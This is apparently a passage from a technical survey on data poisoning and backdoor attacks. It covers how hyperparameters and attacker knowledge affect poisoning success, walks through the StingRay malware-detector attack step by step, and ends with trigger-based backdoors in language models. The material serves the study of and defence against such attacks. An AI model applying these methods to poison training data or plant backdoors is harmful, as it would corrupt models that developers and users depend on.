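Once per epoch, a poisoned example moves the weights by η/B times its gradient, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Over E epochs, its total contribution to the weight updates is roughly ηE/B times its typical gradient. The same is true of every clean example, so these hyperparameters do not change the poison's share of the total. They change how far training gets and how closely the model fits rare examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, note that longer training and larger size help a model memorise unusual examples, and so learn a backdoor.

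Batch size also affects how many training batches contain poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% and a batch size of 64, about 94% of batches contain none.

Regularisation does change the balance between poisoned and clean examples. Suppose one weight responds only to the yellow sticker from the backdoor example. The poison pushes this weight up by pg on average, where p is the poisoning rate and g the typical gradient, and the penalty pulls it back by λw. The two balance at

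w = pg/λ

With p = 0.01 and g = 1, the weight settles at 10 if λ is 0.001 and at 1 if λ is 0.01. The real difference is smaller, because g shrinks as the model learns the poison. Nearly the whole training set contributes to a weight that helps with most clean photographs, so the same penalty affects that weight much less.

Because data augmentation alters the poison itself, Geiping and colleagues' attack lost most of its success until the attacker accounted for the augmentation. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, suggest that augmentation limits indiscriminate attacks by making the model more stable, but may help less against targeted attacks and backdoors.

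### A defender who tunes on trusted data

The same 2020 paper criticised earlier optimised attacks for treating hyperparameters as constants. If the victim chooses λ after collecting the data, poison affects the model twice, once through the weights and once through λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore gave the outer level of the problem two objectives:

defender: minimise L(V, w(P, λ)) over λ

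attacker: maximise A(T, w(P, λ)) over P in Φ

where w(P, λ) is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w, λ)

V is now a small set of trusted examples the defender uses for tuning, and T is the set of inputs on which the attacker wants to do harm. The defender and the attacker both depend on the same inner problem, the training run on clean and poisoned data. λ can also stand for several hyperparameters.

In the worst case, the attacker wants as many errors as possible and also has the trusted set. Then T is V, A is L, and the two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

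min over λ, max over P in Φ: L(V, w(P, λ))

Taken literally, this describes a defender who commits to λ before the attacker chooses the poison. In practice, a company tunes λ after the poison has arrived, so the attacker's maximum should come first, and that order is at least as good for the defender. The order makes no difference at a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. But the problem is not convex, so the search may end at a point that is not a saddle point.

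To search for such a point, the attacker differentiates through a shortened training run, as in back-gradient optimisation, but with respect to both the poison and λ. The attacker then takes a small gradient ascent step on the poison and a small gradient descent step on λ, to simulate the defender's tuning, and trains again.

This attacker knows the training data, the model, the loss, the trusted set and the tuning procedure. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic in most cases and use them to study the worst case. In a follow-up by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, the attacker also knows the value of λ.

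### Fixed and retuned regularisation

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) ran the largest set of experiments, in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They used logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers on three two-class tasks, including one from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
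|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0 and 8 | trouser and pullover | airplane and frog |
| Training examples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Trusted examples for tuning | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Test examples | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Weights in the neural network | 25,393 | 25,393 | 198,785 |
| Simulated training steps, logistic regression | 140 | 160 | 500 |
| Simulated training steps, neural network | 700 | 800 | 800 |
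| Strong fixed penalty, logistic regression | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strong fixed penalty, neural network | 100 | 500 | 500 |

The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training examples, or 35%, in groups of 350. It started from mislabelled copies of clean examples, as usual, and for CIFAR-10 adjusted more than a million pixel values at once. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data. The strong penalties in the table are multipliers of ½‖w‖². Penalizing the absolute size of the weights instead gave similar results.

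Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared defenders who used no regularisation, a strong fixed penalty, or a penalty tuned on the trusted set while the attack was under way. For logistic regression, they added a defender who had chosen λ by cross-validation on clean data and then kept it. (Cross-validation repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.)

Without regularisation, test error rose steeply as the attacker added poison, and the value of λ chosen on clean data gave little protection. The strong fixed penalty kept the error fairly steady but made the model less accurate without an attack, especially on CIFAR-10. The defender who retuned λ did about as well as the unregularised model on clean data and nearly as well as the strong penalty under heavy poisoning. The tuned value of λ rose with the poisoning rate and then levelled off.

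The neural networks showed the same pattern, and regularisation helped them more, probably because a flexible model gives the attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. When each layer had its own λ, the values for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests that the attack affected those layers more. The test error was almost the same as with a single λ.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues showed why λ rises by training logistic regression on 32 points in a plane and trying a single poisoned point in every part of the allowed region. The best λ was largest where the poison would have moved an unregularised boundary most. In the ridge example, a defender who retuned λ on the ten clean points would raise it without limit, because a flat line has a harm of 10 while the poisoned line at λ = 2 has a harm of 20.1. Retuning would halve the harm but produce a useless model.

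Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that attacks with a fixed λ give too pessimistic a view of regularisation. They are referring to a 2015 attack on feature selection by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, which held λ constant at every poisoning rate. The criticism is right for a victim who retunes λ on trusted data, but the older attacks do not overstate the damage to a victim who chooses λ once and never changes it.

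The experiments also do not show how much the attacker gains from knowing the tuning procedure, because each attacker optimised the poison against the defender who then trained on it. Measuring that gain would also require testing an attacker who wrongly assumes a fixed λ against a defender who retunes it. If that attacker did nearly as much damage as one who knew about the retuning, keeping the procedure secret would do little to protect the victim.

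A larger trusted set did not always help the defender, because this attacker used it too. Against unregularised logistic regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger set made the attack more damaging, because the poison no longer overfitted to a few trusted examples. With a tuned λ, test error was lower with the smaller set on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it was lower with the larger set on CIFAR-10.

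### When the tuning data are poisoned too

Retuning protects the model only because the trusted examples are clean. If a share q of the tuning set is poison, the defender minimises

(1 − q) × loss on clean examples + q × loss on poison

The second term is smallest for a model that has learned the poison, so it favours weaker regularisation. If the ridge example were tuned on the whole poisoned training set, the best λ would be zero, the opposite of the result from tuning on the clean points.

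Ordinary cross-validation has this problem because it takes its tuning and training examples from the same untrusted data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue this, but all their experiments use a clean tuning set, so they do not measure how quickly the benefit disappears as poison enters the tuning set, or whether a tuning set with less poison than the training set still helps.

Tuning λ on even a perfectly clean set can miss a backdoor. Indiscriminate poison raises the error on ordinary examples, and tuning can respond to that. A backdoor leaves accuracy on those examples almost unchanged, so trusted photographs without the sticker give the defender no reason to raise λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

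### Backdoor learning curves

Regularisation can still hinder a backdoor if the defender applies it for other reasons. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured this by giving the poisoned examples an adjustable weight β:

w(β) minimises L(D, w) + βL(P, w) + λΩ(w)

Here L(D, w) and L(P, w) are the losses without the penalty. Poisoned examples have no effect on training at β = 0 and count the same as clean ones at β = 1. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test images with the trigger, scored against the attacker's label, as β rises from 0 to 1. A steep early fall means the model learns the backdoor easily.

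For a convex model, the slope at the start of the curve needs no retraining:

slope = −g_T · H⁻¹ g_P

where g_T is the gradient of the loss on the triggered test images, g_P the gradient on the poison, and H the Hessian of the training objective. Regularisation adds to H, which makes the bowl steeper and the slope flatter. Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope to lie between −1 and 1, with values near 1 for models that learn the backdoor fastest.

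They tested linear and kernel classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each task had 1,500 training examples, usually with 10% poison. Weaker regularisation, more poison and larger or more visible triggers all made the curves fall faster. For some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but didn't learn the backdoor, because it wasn't flexible enough to fit both. A larger trigger shrank this safe region. They advise regularising as strongly as a small loss of accuracy allows. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that, for linear classifiers, the safe region lies among the weakly regularised models.

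The neural network experiments varied the number of epochs and the size of the network. The table shows how often the trigger worked after public networks were fine-tuned on Imagenette.

| Network | Poisoning rate | 10 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

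Training for five times as many epochs added about ten percentage points at the lower poisoning rate and less than one at the higher rate. Changing the architecture at 5% poison and ten epochs added 30 points. In this experiment, training length mattered mainly at the lower poisoning rate, and it mattered less than the architecture.

The slope is much less informative for these networks. With the smallest step in β, ResNet-18 scored 0.9955 after ten epochs at both poisoning rates, although the backdoor worked more than twice as often at the higher rate.

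Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have the defender plant a backdoor while tuning, to find hyperparameters that resist backdoors. The defender adds a patch covering 5% of the image to a few training examples, gives them all the same label, and measures how often the patch makes the model predict that label. Such a large patch is easier to learn than a realistic trigger, so settings that stop the model from learning it should also hinder real attacks. One CIFAR-10 model learned the patch from three images in 50,000. The defender then searches for settings that reduce the patch's effect while keeping accuracy high. The resulting models needed three to five times as much poison before they learned a backdoor, with a small loss of accuracy.

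The settings that matter for accuracy differed from those that matter for resistance to poisoning. On Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's importance scale for CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser scored 0.36 for accuracy but 0.05 for resistance, while momentum scored 0.01 for accuracy and 0.07 for resistance. The learning rate and batch size each scored 0.03 for accuracy and 0.05 for resistance. A victim who tunes only for accuracy may therefore choose settings that are vulnerable to poisoning, and an attacker who predicts the most accurate settings may still guess wrongly about the ones that affect the attack.

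### Changing the settings while the poison stays the same

Recent studies have found different effects of the learning rate on poisoning. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), lower learning rates disproportionately reduced a backdoor's success in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studies textual inversion, a method for teaching an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. Higher learning rates improved the results on clean pictures but worsened them under two of the three kinds of poison tested. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the attack on Pythia, a family of open language models, needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches at two learning rates, with noisier results at the higher one.

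Lachnit and Karame, by contrast, found that higher learning rates protect the model. The difference probably comes from federated learning. When one company trains on a mixed data set, a single learning rate multiplies the clean and the poisoned gradients alike. In federated learning, honest participants use η_b and malicious ones can use any rate η_m. If a share α of the participants is malicious and the two groups' gradients are equally long and opposed, the malicious side wins only when

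α η_m > (1 − α) η_b

If 10% of participants are malicious, they would need a learning rate more than nine times as high. Raising η_b makes the honest updates larger without strengthening the poison.

Lachnit and Karame trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and tested four recent backdoor attacks. The malicious participants saw the honest participants' settings and could choose their own. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change lowered the highest backdoor success rate achieved with any of the malicious settings tested.

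| Honest setting | Change | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Epochs per round | 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size | 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | training unstable |
| Momentum | 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, had little effect during the attack but made the backdoor fade much sooner afterwards. Changing the momentum lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 24.8 points, so it is a poor defence.

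Knowing the honest participants' settings helped the attacker. When honest participants used a learning rate of 0.1, doubling it for the malicious participants raised FCBA's success by about 11 points compared with copying it. But well-chosen honest settings still limited how much the attacker could gain by adapting. The original evaluation of A3FL used settings that favoured the attack, in which the honest learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame held that rate constant at 0.02, backdoor success after the attack fell by about 42%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

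The rows of the table cover ranges of different widths, so comparing them does not show which settings matter most. In a regression that put the settings on a common scale, the learning rate and the number of epochs had the clearest effects during the attack. Batch size and weight decay had the most effect on how long the backdoor lasted. Together, the five settings explained only 19% of the variation in success during the attack. These results come from attackers who control their own training as well as their data, while an ordinary poisoner does not control training.

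Evidence on weight decay is mixed outside federated learning. *Backdoor Learning Curves* favours strong regularisation for weakening backdoors, but *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* reports that less weight decay can also weaken them at normal learning rates and low poisoning rates. One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights. Shrinking the weights then mainly makes each training step larger relative to them, so weight decay acts partly like a higher learning rate.

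The choice of optimiser can decide whether an attack works. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small language model on lists of numbers written by a model under instructions to answer in German. The prompts paired with these lists contained the name Michael, which became the trigger. The fine-tuned model could learn to answer in German when a prompt contained Michael if it was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, but it never did so with plain SGD. In a second experiment, on old-fashioned bird names, the model trained with SGD learned the unwanted behaviour but did not tie it to the trigger.

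Clarke and colleagues also found that a poison's effect depends on how much clean data surrounds it. They fine-tuned a small MNIST network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled digits from other classes. The patch then made the network classify 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Without those images, the training data did not show whether the patch or the digit's shape determined the label. An attacker who tests poison without similar clean data may therefore wrongly conclude that it does not work.

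Nearly all these studies use poison that does not depend on the victim's hyperparameters, such as a fixed patch with a wrong label. They show how much a setting changes the result, but not how much more damage an attacker could do by optimising the poison for that setting. MetaPoison comes closer to measuring this because its poison was made by simulating training. The poison lost only some of its success when Huang and colleagues changed the victim's settings.

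## How much success is lost when knowledge is missing

When an attacker replaces missing knowledge with a guess, the attack sometimes works almost as well and sometimes fails. Demontis and colleagues derived an approximation that explains part of this difference.

### Why poison transfers at all

Suppose the attacker can move one poisoned example x by a distance of at most ε. Let G be the metagradient with respect to x for the victim's model, and Ĝ the same for the surrogate. If the attacker moves the example by a small step δ, the harm to the victim changes by about

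ΔA ≈ δ · G

The attacker doesn't know G, and so takes the longest allowed step along Ĝ, which is δ = εĜ/‖Ĝ‖. Substituting this gives

ΔA ≈ ε ‖G‖ cos(Ĝ, G)

An attacker with full knowledge has Ĝ = G, so the cosine is 1 and the harm rises by ε‖G‖. With partial knowledge, the attacker achieves a fraction of that increase equal to the cosine. If G = (3, 4), Ĝ = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, full knowledge would add 0.5 to the harm, while the surrogate's direction adds 0.3, or 60% as much. The length of Ĝ cancels out, so a surrogate can give a badly wrong estimate of the damage and still produce effective poison.

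The size of the victim's gradient, ‖G‖, depends only on the victim, and strong regularisation usually makes it smaller. In the ridge example with the poisoned point at x = 1, the metagradient falls from 5.5 at λ = 2 to 3.8 at λ = 11. The attacker's knowledge affects the alignment, cos(Ĝ, G). With a single feature, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, so a wrong guess at λ often doesn't weaken the attack. With the 784 features of a digit image, the surrogate's gradient can point partly in the wrong direction.

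Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss. The formula describes one small step, but a real attack takes many and stops at a local optimum of the surrogate's loss. To estimate the variance, they train the surrogate on several samples from the same distribution and compare the loss at the same attack point. If the loss varies a lot between samples, the optimum is probably specific to one sample, and the victim's model may have no similar optimum. The attacker can measure this variance without the victim's model, which the other two quantities require.

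### When a simpler surrogate is better

The ridge example also shows that a wrong surrogate can produce a stronger attack than the right one. The victim uses λ = 2, and the attacker starts with the poisoned point at x = −1. An attacker who knows λ gets stuck at x = −2, where the harm is 0.63. An attacker who wrongly assumes λ = 11 has a more regularised surrogate, whose slope at the starting point is 0.68 instead of 1.15. This slope is below the clean value of 1 rather than above it, so harm on the surrogate increases with x and the loop moves the point to x = 7. That point does a harm of 19.9 to the real victim.

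At the start, the two metagradients have opposite signs, so the first-order formula predicts that the surrogate's poison will fail. The first steps do reduce the harm to the victim. But the surrogate has no local optimum at x = −2 to stop the search, so the attacker eventually finds a poison that does much more harm. Alignment at the starting point therefore only roughly predicts the success of an attack that moves the poison a long way.

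Demontis and colleagues also found that, for some pairings of surrogate and victim, poison made on the surrogate did more damage than poison made on the victim's own model. They suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to better local optima. Their experiments trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 images for training, 1,000 for measuring the harm and another 1,000 for testing. The attacker added up to 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The surrogates were logistic regression, a ridge classifier and two support vector machines (SVMs), the widest-margin classifiers that Biggio and colleagues had attacked. Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version, with settings that differed by a factor of 10 for ridge and 10,000 for the linear SVM.

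As the formula suggests, white-box poison did more damage to weakly regularised victims. Judging by the significance tests, this held in all ten random splits of the data for three of the four algorithms, and in nine of ten for ridge. Poison also transferred more successfully between surrogates and victims whose gradients were more closely aligned.

No surrogate was best in every case, but the most harmful poison usually came from one about as regularised as the victim, because its gradients were better aligned with the victim's. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception, and seemed to transfer better to linear victims in general. Among the SVM surrogates, those with higher variance did better. Demontis and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for simple surrogates in attacks that alter the inputs of a finished model. They argue that in poisoning, alignment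 matters more than variance because the loss is fairly stable for most classifiers. They advise a poisoner to find out how strongly the victim is regularised and to match it.

This makes knowing λ more valuable than it was in the ridge example, though the evidence is thin. In a test on photographs of faces, with 300 training images, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75). Each algorithm was also tested at only two levels of regularisation, so a poisoner may need only a rough idea of the right level. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were quite robust to all the poison, and so were neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. These models may be flexible enough to fit a few poisoned images without changing their predictions on the rest.

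### StingRay and three measures of success

Demontis and colleagues' attacker lacked the victim's data and algorithm at the same time. Suciu and colleagues removed one kind of knowledge at a time, using a targeted clean-label attack of their own called StingRay. In their main example, the target is a malicious Android app that a malware detector should pass as harmless. The attack works as follows:

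1. The attacker trains a surrogate on the data and features available.
2. They pick an example that already has the label they want, here a harmless app, and that lies close to the target.
3. They change a few of its features, chosen at random, to match the target's. Different poisoned examples copy different features, so together they associate all of these features with the wrong label.
4. They discard the example if its own effect on the surrogate is suspiciously large. Otherwise they add it to the poison and retrain the surrogate.
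5. They repeat this until the surrogate misclassifies the target or the poison budget runs out.
6. They launch the attack only if the surrogate misclassifies the target and is still accurate on other examples.

For the experiments on missing knowledge, Suciu and colleagues left out the filter in step 4. They also checked whether harmless apps would keep their label after such changes. Of 11,847 apps that the scanning service VirusTotal rated harmless before they were altered, 89% kept that rating.

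Because of the decision in step 6, an attacker can fail either by launching an attack that doesn't work on the victim or by abandoning one that would have worked. Suciu and colleagues therefore report three success rates, each as a share of all attempts. *Perceived* success is the share that works on the attacker's surrogate. *Actual* success is the share that works on the victim when the attacker launches only the attacks that worked on the surrogate. *Potential* success is the share that would work on the victim if the attacker launched every attack.

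### An attacker against a malware detector

The victim was Drebin, a linear SVM that classifies Android apps by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code. Its training set had 85,148 apps, and the attacker could add at most 425 poisoned ones (0.5%). Suciu and colleagues repeated the attack for 1,717 malicious targets.

| What the attacker had | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
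|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything except the hyperparameters | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| A different linear learner | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| A tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| 43,865 other apps from the same distribution | 36% | 29% | 39% |
| 8,514 other apps from the same distribution | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

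Hiding features from the attacker protected this detector far better than hiding anything else. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded less than a quarter as often as one with full knowledge. The attacker had no warning of this, because the attack worked on the surrogate model 77% of the time. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate being a very poor approximation of the victim model.

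Poison that works on the attacker's surrogate model can fail on the victim's model. Suppose the detector is linear, ten features of a malicious app each add one point to its score, and any app with more than three points is flagged. An attacker who can see only six of the features makes poison that brings their weights down to zero. The app now scores zero on the surrogate, but the victim's model also counts the four hidden features, so it gives the app four points and still flags it.

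Missing hyperparameters had a different effect. Actual success fell from 50% to 35%, but potential success was 48%, so the poison was nearly as effective as before. The surrogate used a larger regularisation parameter than the victim, which according to Suciu and colleagues made it harder to poison. The attacker therefore gave up on many attacks that would have worked. Of the attacks they did launch, 92% succeeded. An attacker willing to waste poison could have ignored the surrogate's result and recovered almost the whole loss. The loop stops early only when the surrogate misclassifies the target, so an abandoned attack has normally used its full budget of 425 apps, compared with an average of about 77 for a successful attack with full knowledge.

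Too little data had the opposite effect and made the attacker overconfident. When the attacker had a tenth of the training set, attacks worked on the surrogate 69% of the time, but only about 40% of these also worked on the victim. A model is easier to poison when it has few clean examples to offset the poison.

The data rows also distinguish between having part of the victim's training set and having only similar data. An attacker with 8,514 apps succeeded 27% of the time when the apps came from the victim's training set and 21% when they were only similar. With five times as many similar apps, the success rate rose to 29%, so in this experiment a large substitute data set was at least as useful as a small part of the real one.

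Suciu and colleagues also limited which features the attacker could change. In one test, the attacker could change only those in the app's manifest, a file that lists its permissions and components. These make up about 40% of all features. Success fell to 32% when the attacker knew everything else, and to 16% when the attacker also had only a tenth of the training data. The second figure is close to the 17% expected if each restriction independently removes its own share of the successes. This is a single case, but it suggests that an attacker who lacks several things at once may do much worse than any one row of the table shows.

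Limits on what the attacker can change mattered even more in another of the paper's tests, on software that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 63% of the time when they could influence many of the features and 5% when they could influence few.

### The same attack on images

On CIFAR-10, missing knowledge made much less difference. The victim was a small convolutional network with 78% accuracy, and the attacker had 100 target images. With full knowledge, 70 attacks succeeded. A surrogate with one layer fewer gave 65 successes, and one with half as many neurons in its fully connected layers gave 67.

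Differences of three or five images out of 100 are too small to mean much. Even the attacker with full knowledge succeeded in 78 attacks on the surrogate but only 70 on the victim, although the two networks had the same architecture, data and settings. Suciu and colleagues traced this gap to the software, which processed the images in a slightly different order each time. The attacker lost eight successes to chance differences between two training runs, more than were lost by using the wrong architecture.

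The architectures were also closely related, and the attacker's task was easy in other ways. The victim model was already trained and then updated its weights on batches in which at least an eighth of the images were poison. The wrong label was always the class the surrogate scored second-highest. These conditions are very different from those facing an attacker who posts a few images and waits for somebody to train a network from scratch.

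Hiding part of each image had little effect either. When Suciu and colleagues cropped 3 pixels from each edge of the attacker's images, 71 attacks succeeded, and when they cropped 6 pixels, 63 did. (A caption in the paper gives the hidden share of the pixels as 39% and 66%, but these must be the visible shares, because cropping 6 and 3 pixels from each edge of a 32 × 32 image leaves 39% and 66% of it.) An attacker who could see two fifths of an image kept 90% of the full-knowledge success rate, while the malware attacker with three fifths of the features kept 24%. The middle of a photograph usually contains most of the object, and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, whereas a hidden permission in an Android app may have no such substitute.

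This robustness comes from the poisoning attack rather than the image task. In the same paper, an established attack that alters the inputs of a trained digit classifier succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 10% and 20% of the time when the attacker had a smaller network.

### Why more knowledge did not always help

Several of these results are the opposite of what one would expect. An attacker who had 80% of the victim's images and some others from the same source, 45,000 in all, succeeded on 69 targets. With more of the other images, for a total of 50,000, the number fell to 62. Suciu and colleagues think step 2 of the attack explains this. Each poisoned image is made from a base image, and it works partly because the victim also trains on that base image. The more of the other images the attacker has, the more often the base image is one the victim did not train on.

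Restrictions can also help the attacker. When the attacker could change only 75% of the pixels, 78 attacks succeeded, compared with 70 without the limit. Smaller changes may have left the surrogate's other predictions intact, allowing more attacks to pass the accuracy check in step 6. With only 100 targets, part of the improvement could again be due to chance.

Another, more general reason is that knowledge only helps an attack that uses it well. An attacker who always found the best possible poison could never do worse with more information, because they could ignore it. Real attacks don't always find the best poison. StingRay picks features at random and gives up according to a fixed rule, and gradient-based attacks are limited by local optima. So when a grey-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack was probably not the strongest available.

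### White-box, grey-box and black-box side by side

Reviews tend to describe the effect of missing knowledge in general terms. Zhao and colleagues write that partial knowledge allows more targeted and efficient poisoning than black-box attackers can manage. Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim. Citing Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, they say that attacks relying on surrogates suffer a severe drop in performance, and they give this as their reason for testing only attackers who know the data and architecture. Two papers report more mixed results from running the same attack in all three settings.

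*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate model to optimise a faint backdoor trigger that is blended into the whole image. The attacker adjusts the trigger until adding it gives images of every class nearly the same features. According to the paper's analysis, these features lie in a sparsely populated region between the classes, where a few poisoned examples are enough to decide which label the victim's model gives. The attack used a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or five images on CIFAR-10.

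Their white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and has data from the same distribution. The grey-box attacker has similar data but uses a different architecture, and the black-box attacker has neither similar data nor the victim's architecture. Even the white-box attacker lacks the trained weights, so it would count as grey-box under NIST's definitions. The table gives the average success rate over three data sets, three networks of each type, and poison with and without changed labels. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are applied here to images.

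| Victim | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Transformers | 99.1% | 94.6% | 93.3% |

For convolutional networks, the success rate is so close to 100% that more knowledge can hardly improve it. On CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with 100 classes, the black-box attack succeeded just as often as the white-box attack but left more evidence. Black-box poison lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 3.6 points, while white-box poison changed it by between −1.0 and +0.3 points.

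Attacks on transformers were less successful when the attacker used the wrong kind of architecture. The grey-box and black-box attackers made their triggers on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, which lowered their success rate by 4.5 percentage points on average. The lack of similar data lowered it by only another 1.3 points. In the worst case, success fell from 99.9% to 87.4%. The amount of data mattered at least as much as the architecture. Feng and colleagues report success rates of about 90% to 92.5% with a surrogate data set 5% as large as the victim's, and at least 99.5% with one 15% to 20% as large.

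The other comparison comes from *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), which studies continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another. Such models tend to forget earlier tasks, and the attacker wants to make them forget more. The attack is related to gradient matching. It keeps the correct labels on images from later tasks but slightly alters the images so that their training gradient resembles that of mislabelled images from the first task.

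The white-box attacker has the model's current weights and the data from both tasks. The grey-box attacker knows the architecture but trains a surrogate on substitute data for the first task, and the black-box attacker also has to guess the architecture. Liu and Ditzler used five-task versions of standard data sets and poisoned tasks four and five. The table shows how many percentage points of first-task accuracy the model lost, compared with clean training, when 5% of the later data was poison. EWC, online EWC and SI are methods that discourage changes to weights that are important for earlier tasks. Generative replay trains a second network to produce data resembling the old data, and mixes that data into later training.

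| Learning method and data | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 7.5 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 30.2 |
| Online EWC, rotated digits | 12.5 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated digits | 12.1 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 33.1 |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 9.9 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 76.7 |
| Generative replay, digits in pairs | 21.5 | 20.4 | 23.5 | 82.9 |
| Generative replay, house numbers in pairs | 11.2 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 56.3 |

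Liu and Ditzler conclude that white-box attacks do the most damage. Their figures support this for the rotated digits, where the black-box attacker caused between 45% and 64% of the white-box damage. In the last two rows, the black-box attacker did the most damage, but the differences are no larger than the margins of error, which reach about four points. The safest conclusion there is that knowledge made no measurable difference. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 3%, all three attacks removed only two or three points.

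Label flipping, shown in the last column, did about 2.6 to 7.8 times as much damage as the white-box attack, which is more striking than any difference between the settings. Here it means adding images from the first task, with random wrong labels, to the later training data, which requires no surrogate or knowledge of the model. An attacker who can submit mislabelled images gains far more from that ability than from the model's weights. However, the altered images are harder to detect than the mislabelled ones.

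### Which knowledge was worth most

For the malware detector, knowing the features mattered most, followed by knowing the training data. For Zügner and Günnemann's citation networks, knowing the data mattered most. For image classifiers, knowing the family of the architecture mattered more than knowing its details. StingRay lost almost no success when transferred between similar small networks, while Zheng and Li's attack lost about 17 percentage points between somewhat different ones. Geiping and colleagues' attack lost most of its effect on VGG11 when the surrogates did not include that network. For simple linear classifiers of digits, where everyone knows the features, the level of regularisation seems to have mattered most.

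The alignment formula suggests an explanation for this pattern. Missing knowledge greatly reduces the attack's success when it turns the surrogate's gradient away from the victim's. Hidden features remove whole components of the gradient, and a different family of networks can change its direction everywhere. A slightly different λ, or one layer more or less, mostly changes the gradient's length. This explanation is plausible but not established, because no one has measured alignment across all these systems.

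The figures do not carry over to other victims. Suciu and colleagues tested 1,717 apps, but on one linear detector from 2014 with an explicit list of features. A detector that learns its own features from the raw file has no such list for a defender to hide. Demontis and colleagues trained their digit classifiers on 500 examples, and in their paper, first posted in 2018, they described efficient indiscriminate poisoning of neural networks as an open problem. Engstrom and colleagues have since gone a long way towards solving it. Exact knowledge of a deep network's training could now help a poisoner more than these older attacks could show.

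The choice of targets can also affect success more than the attacker's knowledge does. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching with VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, using an attacker who knew the architecture and the data. The attack succeeded 9.4% of the time on the images that clean models had learned most reliably and 96.9% of the time on images in the middle of the range. An experiment that compares a grey-box attack with a white-box one therefore has to use the same targets for both, as Suciu and colleagues did. Even then, the drop in success it measures may apply only to targets of similar difficulty.

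Results from small image classifiers are weak evidence about language models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on language models that works regardless of which model wrote the data and which model trains on it.

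## Partial knowledge in attacks on language models

Developers of language models publish far more about how they train them than makers of malware detectors do. Meta, Google and Alibaba release model weights that anyone can download and fine-tune. The research group EleutherAI also published the code, saved checkpoints and optimiser states of its Pythia models, so outsiders can rerun parts of the original training. Souly, Rando and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining from its halfway point with poisoned samples added to the data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

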